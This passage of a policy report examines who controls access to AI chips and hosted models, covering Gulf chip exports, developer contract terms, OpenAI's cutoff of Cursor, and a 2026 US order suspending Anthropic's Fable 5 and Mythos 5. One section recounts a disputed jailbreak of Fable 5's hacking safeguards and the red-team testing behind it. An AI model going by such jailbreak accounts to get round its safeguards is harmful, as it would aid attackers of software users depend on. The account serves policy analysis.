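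Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions but less favourable access to American chips. In May 2025 its sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, HUMAIN, which has talked of about six gigawatts of capacity by 2034. In November 2025 the United States authorised HUMAIN to buy the same number of chips as G42, subject to security and reporting conditions. HUMAIN's chief executive has promised not to buy Huawei equipment. Saudi Arabia did not receive the Emirates' new status in July 2026, so HUMAIN still depends on individual licences. It has deals with both Nvidia and AMD, but the American government could order a stop to both.

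Stronger export controls explain only part of the difference between the two countries, and the Emirates' role in the war probably mattered more. BIS cited both that role and Emirati efforts to prevent diversion. However, according to Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items*, the Emirates are the only member of their new export group outside the multilateral control regimes.

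### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The US government also wants to sell AI systems to countries without the Emirates' money or military ties. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025, and the Commerce Department opened applications in April 2026. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. If the department selects a package, federal agencies can support the sale with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

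A foreign partner may therefore get a complete system on better financial terms, but it has to accept American rules on who may use the system. The suppliers must still comply with export controls, and selection doesn't guarantee that BIS will license the chips or let the service continue.

CNAS worries that buyers will avoid American products because they fear "kill switches" and American access to their data. It recommends financing confidential computing, giving local companies a larger role and offering American open-weight models. Of these, only open-weight models would help much if Washington later ordered suppliers to stop serving a buyer, and only if the buyer could run them on its own machines. CNAS (2026) observed in February that many governments are hedging against such a cutoff.

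Pax Silica is a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025. Its members cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain were among the early signatories, and the Emirates joined in January 2026. Members pledge to protect sensitive technology, reduce risky dependence on other suppliers and look for joint investments. They gain a place in supply-chain discussions and a better chance of taking part in projects, but the declaration is not legally binding and does not guarantee them any quantity of chips. Membership did not protect Singapore when BIS imposed its new licence requirement in November 2026.

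### The Sovereign AI Index

Few governments can make a deal as large as the Emirates', but many want computing power at home. The Center for a New American Security's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) tracks their efforts outside the United States and China. It includes a project only if the government has made a documented commitment, has contributed money or other resources, and treats AI capacity as a national interest. Where the budget is public, the government's contribution must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. Computing projects must also place their machines in the country or region concerned.

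The first edition, in April 2026, covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The August update covers 184 projects. The share of infrastructure and model projects with a disclosed foreign partner fell from 69% to 63% between the two editions.

Some entries leave out foreign suppliers, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean governments have become more independent. The entry for a Spanish health supercomputer doesn't specify its chips. The entry for A.X K1, a South Korean language model, lists only Korean partners, although its developers trained it on Nvidia H200s. The true share of projects that need foreign technology is therefore probably well above 63%.

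CNAS finds that national data centres only move dependence from American cloud companies to other American technology. Nvidia alone supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Installed chips would keep running after a cut-off, but the American company Oracle could still interrupt the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which it operates for the emirate's government. The data stay in the emirate.

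The index is better at showing how widespread these projects are than how much capacity they provide. A $2 million cluster and Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion cloud each count as one project. The investment totals also combine announced plans with money already spent. The Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment but may not have two-thirds of the machines.

### Bargaining power after delivery

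The exporter has most of the bargaining power before the chips arrive, but this can change. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies, the economist Raymond Vernon described a similar shift, which he called the "obsolescing bargain". A mining or oil company could demand generous terms while a host government needed its money and skills. Once the company had paid for a mine or an oil field it could not move, the government could raise taxes or take a share. In 1974, for example, Abu Dhabi's government took 60% of the emirate's main oil concessions.

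A host has similar advantages over the owner of a data centre. It controls the land, the power lines and the police, and it can delay permits or keep foreign engineers out. But an oil field can produce for decades, whereas AI chips become much less competitive within about five years and need spare parts and software support in the meantime. The exporter can withhold replacement chips, parts and support. In the Emirates, BIS can also let G42's approval lapse, and under the November 2026 rule it can require permission for a change in how installed chips are used.

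The exporter keeps more leverage over the host if it delivers the chips in stages. Suppose it plans to send five equal batches, one a year. A host that seized the chips after the first batch would gain one batch and lose the next four, but after the fourth it would gain four and lose one, so seizure becomes more tempting as the project nears completion. However, if chips last about five years, the first batch will need replacing soon after the last one arrives, and the exporter could withhold the replacements.

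A host could physically seize a data centre, but that alone would not give it the models running there. With enough warning, the operator could lock its accounts and delete the weights remotely. The chips would still be valuable, because the host's engineers could probably install other software and run open-weight models. If the Emirates seized a data centre, they would lose future chips, the American companies' cooperation and perhaps some of the military support they need against Iran, so seizure seems unlikely while relations remain good.

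Russia's seizure of leased aircraft is a useful precedent for what a host country might do if relations broke down. When Western sanctions forced leasing companies to end their Russian contracts in 2022, Russia kept about 400 aircraft worth roughly $10 billion. Its airlines continued to fly many of them using parts taken from other planes or bought through middlemen. Russia took the aircraft after it had lost its legal supply, so it had little reason to protect the relationship. An exporter that cut off every chip, update and service at once could put a host in the same position, whereas delaying only the next batch of chips would leave the host with more to lose.

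Secret diversion is a different problem, because the host would hope to keep receiving chips. Moving a large cluster would be hard to hide, since the chips for Stargate's first 200 megawatts would fill about 1,400 racks, each weighing more than a tonne and connected to liquid cooling. Smaller quantities would be easier to move, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates partly to watch for such diversion.

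Giving a forbidden customer a login would be easier than moving the chips. A national company that runs its own data centre could do this without a foreign operator noticing. If an American company runs the machines, its staff can see the accounts and refuse the customer. The exporter therefore has good reason to care more about who operates a site than about who owns the building.

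## Access conditions set by AI developers and cloud companies

A company that runs a hosted model can refuse a customer without a government order. It sets its conditions in standard terms that most customers accept online, though the largest customers can negotiate their own contracts. The company can enforce these conditions quickly because every request passes through its machines, where software can log or reject it. Finding out who is behind an account and what they intend to do is much harder.

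| Condition | How a company enforces it in a hosted service | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Supported countries | It blocks connections, phone numbers and payment cards from elsewhere | Users route their traffic through a permitted country or buy from a reseller |
| Ownership | It asks who owns the customer and checks company registers | Front companies hide the real owner |
| Identity checks | It asks for documents and closes accounts that don't supply them | Some users borrow or steal identities, while honest ones may lack the right papers |
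| Permitted uses | Filters scan requests and answers, and staff review some of them | Users split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, and filters block some legitimate work |
| Data retention | It keeps requests and answers for a time so that it can look for misuse | The customer cannot check what the company keeps, and early deletion makes misuse harder to trace |
| Usage limits | Its servers count an account's requests and reject any above the limit | Users spread the work over several accounts |
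| Staged release | It switches on a new model only for chosen accounts | Partners can leak or lose their logins, and competitors may release similar models |
| Price | It charges for each use, often in advance | A price that a hospital can afford won't deter a well-funded attacker |
| Termination | It disables the account | The customer keeps its saved answers and may open another account under a new name |

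A licence for an open-weight model can contain similar conditions, but its developer has no account to close.

A court order can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve records of its models' answers that it would otherwise have deleted. Customers who had relied on OpenAI's normal deletion schedule had no part in the case.

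### Notice and liability in standard contracts

Suppose the Malaysian hospital drafts its letters to patients with Anthropic's model, Claude, on standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can also suspend the hospital without advance notice if it reasonably believes that the hospital has broken certain rules, that the law prohibits the service, or that continuing "would result in a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". The cost ground is unusually broad because it can apply even if the customer has done nothing wrong. Anthropic may also suspend customers if one of its own suppliers, such as a cloud company, cuts it off.

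A single doctor's misuse could be enough for Anthropic to suspend the whole hospital's access, because the suspension clause covers violations by any user. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement includes a milder step, in which OpenAI asks the customer to suspend only the person concerned. It also gives customers more security during a fixed term, because OpenAI needs a reason to end the contract early, such as a serious breach that the customer fails to correct within 30 days, the customer's closure or insolvency, or a likely intellectual-property claim against the service that OpenAI has no practical way to resolve. But OpenAI can suspend the service immediately if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the terms, or if there is a security emergency. An American hospital could break the terms by entering patients' records without first signing OpenAI's healthcare addendum.

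Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard contract obliges the developer to keep a particular model running. OpenAI's contract requires it to notify customers if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". Customers then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract, which they do by giving 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes the same right from the January 2026 version. OpenAI's 2025 terms let it change trial versions without notice. Price changes took effect 14 days after OpenAI posted them under those terms, and take effect after at most 30 days under Anthropic's. A public hospital that sets its budget once a year may find a large price rise as disruptive as a termination.

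Customers can recover little money. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. If it breaks the contract, it limits damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes "costs of procurement of substitute goods or services". Suppose the hospital paid $20,000 in the previous 12 months and has to spend $60,000 on typists and a replacement system. It would recover nothing if Anthropic had suspended it under the terms. If Anthropic had broken the contract, the hospital still could not recover the $60,000, and it could recover at most $20,000 for any other losses. OpenAI's January 2026 terms also exclude "indirect, punitive, incidental, special, consequential, or exemplary damages".

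To contest a suspension, the hospital would have to spend 45 days trying to settle the dispute before taking it to an arbitrator in San Francisco. It could ask a court for an urgent order to restore the service, but winning might not help for long because Anthropic could still end the contract with 30 days' notice.

Cloud companies promise more warning when they drop a product. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives customers "at least 12 months' prior notice before discontinuing a material functionality" that they use. Google (2026) makes a similar promise in terms it filed for British government buyers, with an exception for cases where it provides a similar replacement. But under AWS terms reproduced by ConductAtlas, AWS can suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" for reasons that include a security risk or possible liability for AWS. The customer still owes fees during the suspension,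 according to ConductAtlas.

The hospital may therefore get more warning if it buys a developer's model through a cloud company, but perhaps not if the developer withdraws the model. AWS does not have to give the full 12 months' notice after a "loss of license rights related to third party intellectual property rights", which could include a developer's withdrawal.

### Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-owned companies

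Anthropic had long refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could still use its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) ended this by excluding organisations, wherever they operate, that are subject to control from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its products. This includes any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in such countries.

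Anthropic said it barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities from buying its AI services because Chinese law can force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also feared that they would use its models to improve their own, a technique called distillation. The rule took effect immediately, according to The Decoder. It covered customers who reached the models through other companies' clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

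Anthropic's rule depends on who owns a customer rather than on what the customer has done. A Singapore dental chain with a Chinese majority owner would lose access even if it used Claude only to book appointments. This makes the rule easier to apply than a case-by-case judgement about risk, but also cruder. It could also exclude more companies than the American chip rules, because it covers owners in any country Anthropic does not support, while the chip rules cover owners in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo.

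The Decoder described Anthropic as the first major American AI company to adopt such a policy, so the dental chain could presumably still have used other American developers' models. It could also have run an open-weight model. If the other leading developers adopted the same rule, the chain would have to depend much more on open-weight models and Chinese suppliers.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI models from several developers. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*.

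Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI. It also said that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

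OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice before withdrawing its models, and it said this was the most the contract allowed. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. OpenAI also refused to supply future models, so Cursor's service would fall behind even before the cutoff.

*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market-research company IDC, argues that OpenAI used access to its models as a competitive weapon. OpenAI sells its own coding program, Codex, and gains if Cursor becomes less attractive. However, Cursor's users could still connect to supported OpenAI models with their own accounts, and many could switch to another developer's model within Cursor, which limits the harm to them. Letting users connect their own accounts somewhat weakens OpenAI's explanation,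 since requests and answers would still pass through software that SpaceX owns, though OpenAI would at least have a direct contract with each user. Both motives probably played a part, and outsiders have no good way to tell which mattered more.

In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to its models with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell its models to OpenAI.

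### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

The two leading developers have also limited who can use certain models from the start. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the companies chose the partners themselves until the US government intervened.

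Nobody outside the programmes had access. Neither company had to give notice, because nobody lost an existing service. Those without access could instead use the developers' public models, which had tighter limits on cyber work. OpenAI said in its September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. The Malaysian hospital could benefit without joining if the maker of its operating system is a partner and repairs a flaw, but it still couldn't use Mythos to check programs its own staff had written. A security company outside the programme is at a disadvantage because a competitor inside it can offer customers a better inspection.

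### How much discretion should a company have?

The safety argument for company discretion is strongest when speed matters. Developers often see misuse first, and if they had to wait weeks for permission to suspend an account, an attacker could complete an attack in that time. Restricting access to a new model also lets a developer learn about its dangers while few people can use it.

Developers also want ordinary commercial freedom. Their computing power is limited, so taking on one large customer can slow service for others. If the law forced them to supply everyone, a judge or regulator would have to set a price and a standard of service for products that change every few months.

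But this freedom also lets a developer protect its own products. Anthropic forbids customers from using its services to build "a competing product or service" unless it approves. As Anthropic enters new markets, more of its customers become competitors and may need that approval, even if their businesses haven't changed.

Anthropic's standard terms don't require it to give a reason when it terminates an agreement with 30 days' notice. A hospital that doesn't know why it lost a service can't correct a mistake or know what kind of replacement it needs. When many public bodies rely on the same few developers, a private company's change of plans can interrupt public services, and patients have no say in the decision.

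Safety can justify immediate suspensions and small first releases, but it does little to justify cutting off a law-abiding hospital with a month's notice. Developers could give written reasons and several months' notice for ordinary business decisions while keeping the power to act at once in an emergency. Longer notice would require them to keep serving unwanted customers and running old models. Amazon and Google already accept a similar burden when they promise 12 months' notice before dropping a cloud product.

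### When competition law requires a company to supply

Competition law normally lets a company choose its customers, with narrow exceptions for companies that have great market power. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. A claimant must first define the market and show that the supplier dominates it. A market share of 50% or more usually creates a presumption of dominance.

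The classic test for a refusal comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. Besides dominance, a claimant has to establish three things:

- The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the claimant in the market where it wants to sell.
- The claimant cannot do business without the supply, because no real or potential substitute exists.
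- The supplier has no objective justification, such as a security risk.

The Austrian publisher's claim failed because it could deliver its papers in other ways. A claimant that wants access to something protected by intellectual property generally also has to show that the refusal blocks a new product that consumers want.

Google had refused to let the energy company Enel's app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. In 2025, the Court of Justice held that a company seeking access to a platform need not show it cannot do without it if the dominant company developed the platform for other companies to use as well. This could help software companies that build on hosted models, because model developers offer their interfaces to outside businesses. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the court found that a dominant supplier had abused its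 position by cutting off an existing customer, the maker of a tuberculosis drug, after deciding to make the drug itself.

Cursor resembles that drug maker in some ways, but it would probably fail to prove that OpenAI is dominant, because several developers sell models that can write software and SpaceX has its own. OpenAI could also cite the earlier breaches it alleges as a justification. Even a good case might be decided too late to help, since the Android Auto ruling came more than six years after Enel first asked for access.

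American law is harder on claimants. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of the four ski mountains at Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that owner tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company. Under that precedent, a claimant usually has to show monopoly power, an earlier voluntary and profitable arrangement, and a decision to give up short-term profits to exclude a rival. The Court later described the case as close to the limit of what the law prohibits. In 2021 a federal judge held that Facebook could lawfully maintain a general policy of denying competing apps access to its programming interfaces.

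These rules would help a hospital even less than they would help Cursor. They mainly protect competition in the market where the refused customer sells, and a hospital that uses Claude to draft letters doesn't compete with Anthropic.

### The European right to switch cloud providers

The EU's Data Act, whose switching rules have applied since September 2025, helps customers leave a cloud provider. To enforce these rules, a customer has to show that the Act covers the service, that it asked to switch and that the provider failed to meet its duties. The customer doesn't have to prove that the provider is dominant.

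A cloud company can't require more than two months' notice before a switch begins. The company then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it shows that a faster one isn't technically feasible. It must keep the service running in the meantime and give the customer at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027 it can no longer charge for the switch.

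These rules clearly cover rented computing power. They probably cover many hosted models too, because the Act applies to on-demand access to shared computing resources, although it was written for ordinary cloud services. The Malaysian hospital could not use the rules, because they protect customers in the EU. A hospital in Lyon could take its prompts, saved answers and settings to another provider, but not the model, because the Act excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. The hospital would then have to test whether its prompts still worked well with the new model.

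The Act also gives the hospital no right to remain a customer. If a developer ended the contract with 30 days' notice, the hospital would have about a third of the time that the Act normally allows for an orderly switch.

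## Government orders on who may use a hosted model

A government may order a developer to stop serving a customer the developer wants to keep. The United States first gave such an order in June 2026, when it told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models. Stanciuc reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) that several accounts called the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

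### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against hacking. It offered the less restricted version, Mythos 5, only to selected organisations. A day later, a well-known X user claimed to have "jailbroken" Fable 5, that is, made it ignore its safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter.

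The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. A Canadian engineer visiting an office in California would count. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign persons because an account doesn't normally show each user's citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed on, so a hospital drafting letters with Fable 5 could have switched to an older one.

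On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners". The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Tech Policy Press. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A list of organisations is much easier to apply than a nationality rule, because Anthropic can check which organisation an account belongs to.

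Lutnick then withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public. It said it was working with the government to offer the model to more organisations, including some abroad, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

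| User | Did the 12 June letter require a licence? | Access, 12–26 June | Access, 26–30 June | Access from 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American using Fable 5 in the United States | No | None | None | Yes |
| Canadian using Fable 5 in Canada | Yes | None | None | Yes |
| Listed American company using Mythos 5 | Only for foreign staff | None | Yes, including foreign staff | Yes |
| Foreign organisation that wants Mythos 5 | Yes | None | None, unless on the list | Wider access planned |

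### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He gave Anthropic no technical details. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", as Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

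Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes how serious the jailbreak was. According to the company, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

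Anthropic conceded that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It tries to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to carry out and to catch the rest by monitoring, which is why it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would halt.

Some outside experts supported Anthropic's account. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought defenders would normally ask such questions. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Still, a request that finds minor flaws in one program might find serious flaws in another, so the demonstration could have revealed a real weakness even if its results were harmless. Officials may also have had intelligence they could not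 publish. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account seems more convincing.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. Sacks described a request that Anthropic turned down, while a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. In an 18 June letter to Lutnick, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked when officials had first raised their concerns and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to respond. They also asked who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria.

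Some critics suspected that the June order was retaliation against Anthropic. The company had earlier refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. But two weeks after the order, the administration also asked OpenAI to restrict a new model. Hostility towards Anthropic may explain why the government acted so harshly, but it probably doesn't explain the whole policy.

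### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
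- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second power fits the order poorly because the order covered every foreign person, including Canadian lawyers as well as Chinese spies. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some basis for their fears, but know of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for all foreign persons.

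The first power is broader, but the four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the Act's consultation process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

The order also depended on treating the use of a hosted model as an export. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract gets an answer but does not receive the weights or the model's code. BIS had advised for years that such remote use was not an export, and the House had passed a bill to give BIS more power over it. Just Security notes that BIS had regularly used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but those are physical goods that leave the country.

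For users inside the United States, Commerce could cite the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one.

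Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, training its own model on the answers. But the export rules already cover a similar case in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but giving a foreigner object code inside the United States is not a deemed export. By this comparison, the possibility of distillation would not make an answer an export either.

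Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself count as technology, because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain items. This could justify blocking dangerous answers. To also block harmless ones, such as contract summaries, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the two kinds. Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than any kind of answer, so it did not rely on this argument.

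The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who had access to the weights themselves. Rozenshtein points out that these employees may have included some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, uses Anthropic's models to make drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. On 23 June Legion sued the government in Washington, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case.

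Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under three laws. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists them as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Administrative Procedure Act. IEEPA is the basis for many American sanctions, but it bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualified. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge federal agencies in court, but the Export Control Reform Act shields BIS from most such challenges, so that part of the claim would have been difficult to win.

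Legion asked the court to cancel the order and to suspend it in the meantime. It dropped its claims within days after the government lifted the order, as Sawicki reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). The court therefore did not rule on whether hosted access is an export. BIS could send a similar letter to another developer and make the same argument. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power doesn't settle the question, because it restricts the supply of chips to data centres.

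The same thing could easily happen again. An order that lasts less than three weeks may end before a customer can find lawyers, show that the order harmed it and persuade a judge to act. Developers could sue sooner, but like companies that need export licences for chips, they may prefer to negotiate. Anthropic's staff were meeting officials almost every day by the time Legion sued.

### Voluntary review and trusted partners

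The administration already had a gentler procedure under an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, which invites developers to show advanced models to the government before release. The review can take up to 30 days and focuses on hacking abilities and other national-security concerns, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Officials see a model before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

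The order states that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the president would have needed support from a statute to create one lawfully. Ten days later, however, Lutnick used export law to impose a licence requirement on two models.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July, after a delay of about twelve days.

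The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers can no longer treat such requests as optional. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but its point about incentives is convincing. A developer that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's best model will hesitate to refuse. However, the Center infers this pressure from the timing and doesn't cite an explicit threat against OpenAI.

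It is less clear who chooses the trusted partners. The government chose them for Mythos 5 in late June, since only those on its list were exempt from the licence requirement. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part in its preview. According to Constantin, two people told CNBC in July that the White House now decided who could join both companies' restricted programmes, through a scheme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

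Both statements could be true, since a company may be free to stay out of the scheme but have to accept the government's choices once it joins. That freedom means less if refusing could lead to an export order. But the claim that the White House approves each recipient comes from two unnamed people, so it needs more support than the claim that the government influences the lists.

Written rules could settle this, but the government hasn't published them. Officials reportedly finished the framework for the voluntary reviews in early August. It was still secret on 13 October, when Lawfare published Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center's analysis, asks which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign customer could therefore lose access, or never receive it,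 under conditions it has no right to see.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Sharing with foreign governments matters a great deal to the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests leading models for dangerous abilities. The June order cut the institute off from Anthropic's two models while it was still evaluating them. In September it reportedly lost pre-release access again, though this was reportedly reversed in October.

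Testing before release is useful because the developer can still fix what the testers find. Once a model is public, the institute can test it like any other customer, but too late to affect the launch. The institute was also one of the outside groups that had tested Fable 5's safeguards. If the United States excludes such a capable ally, American officials who doubt a developer's claims will have fewer independent results to check them against.

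### China's power over its own developers

China's commerce ministry has met large technology companies to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models, according to *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, a Business Standard opinion column that draws partly on Reuters. Officials have also told Moonshot AI to get approval before accepting foreign venture capital. Chinese legal scholars have discussed a law that could limit the most advanced models to domestic users or keep them from the public altogether.

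According to Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, the American and Chinese governments both want a say in when companies release models and who may use them. China's plans seem less advanced than American practice so far, and Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3 in July. But Beijing may find such limits easier to impose, because Chinese companies have less chance of defeating their government in court. A hospital that replaces an American hosted model with a Chinese one is therefore still exposed to a government order, but from Beijing instead of Washington.

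### Can a government stop a dangerous model in time?

Supporters of an emergency power argue that a hosted model could cause serious harm before a court or legislature had time to act. Anthropic largely agrees. It held back its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, and it says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, thinks officials overstated how much Mythos added to existing risks, since attackers can already exploit flaws in much commercial software. Even if CEPA is right about Mythos, a later model might add much more risk.

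Speed matters because attackers can copy a published jailbreak within minutes. One reason not to leave the decision to developers is that they lose revenue when they withdraw a model, so they may play down a danger. If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic played one down in June. The power also works on hosted models, at least at first, since Anthropic switched off both of its models within hours.

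The argument is weaker when it rests on the assumption that stopping one model removes the danger. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, attackers lost little on 12 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop the spread of the most advanced AI. A delay can still give defenders useful time if the model is well ahead of the alternatives. The case for an emergency order is therefore stronger the further the model's abilities exceed those already widely available.

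Officials need enough expertise to tell the two apart. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, said the government had done no preparatory work and had not hired the necessary experts, according to PYMNTS. Without preparation and expertise, mistakes are more likely. A mistaken shutdown does limited damage if it ends after a few days, but much more if it continues indefinitely. An emergency power would be easier to defend if each order expired quickly unless officials presented their evidence to a court or another independent body.

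Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process for these orders. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and court review, and perhaps let Congress overturn the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June that outside assessments should inform decisions to block a model, with protection against political favouritism. Congress has begun to consider bills on the subject, including the AI Kill Switch Act.

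### Secret criteria and the harm to defenders

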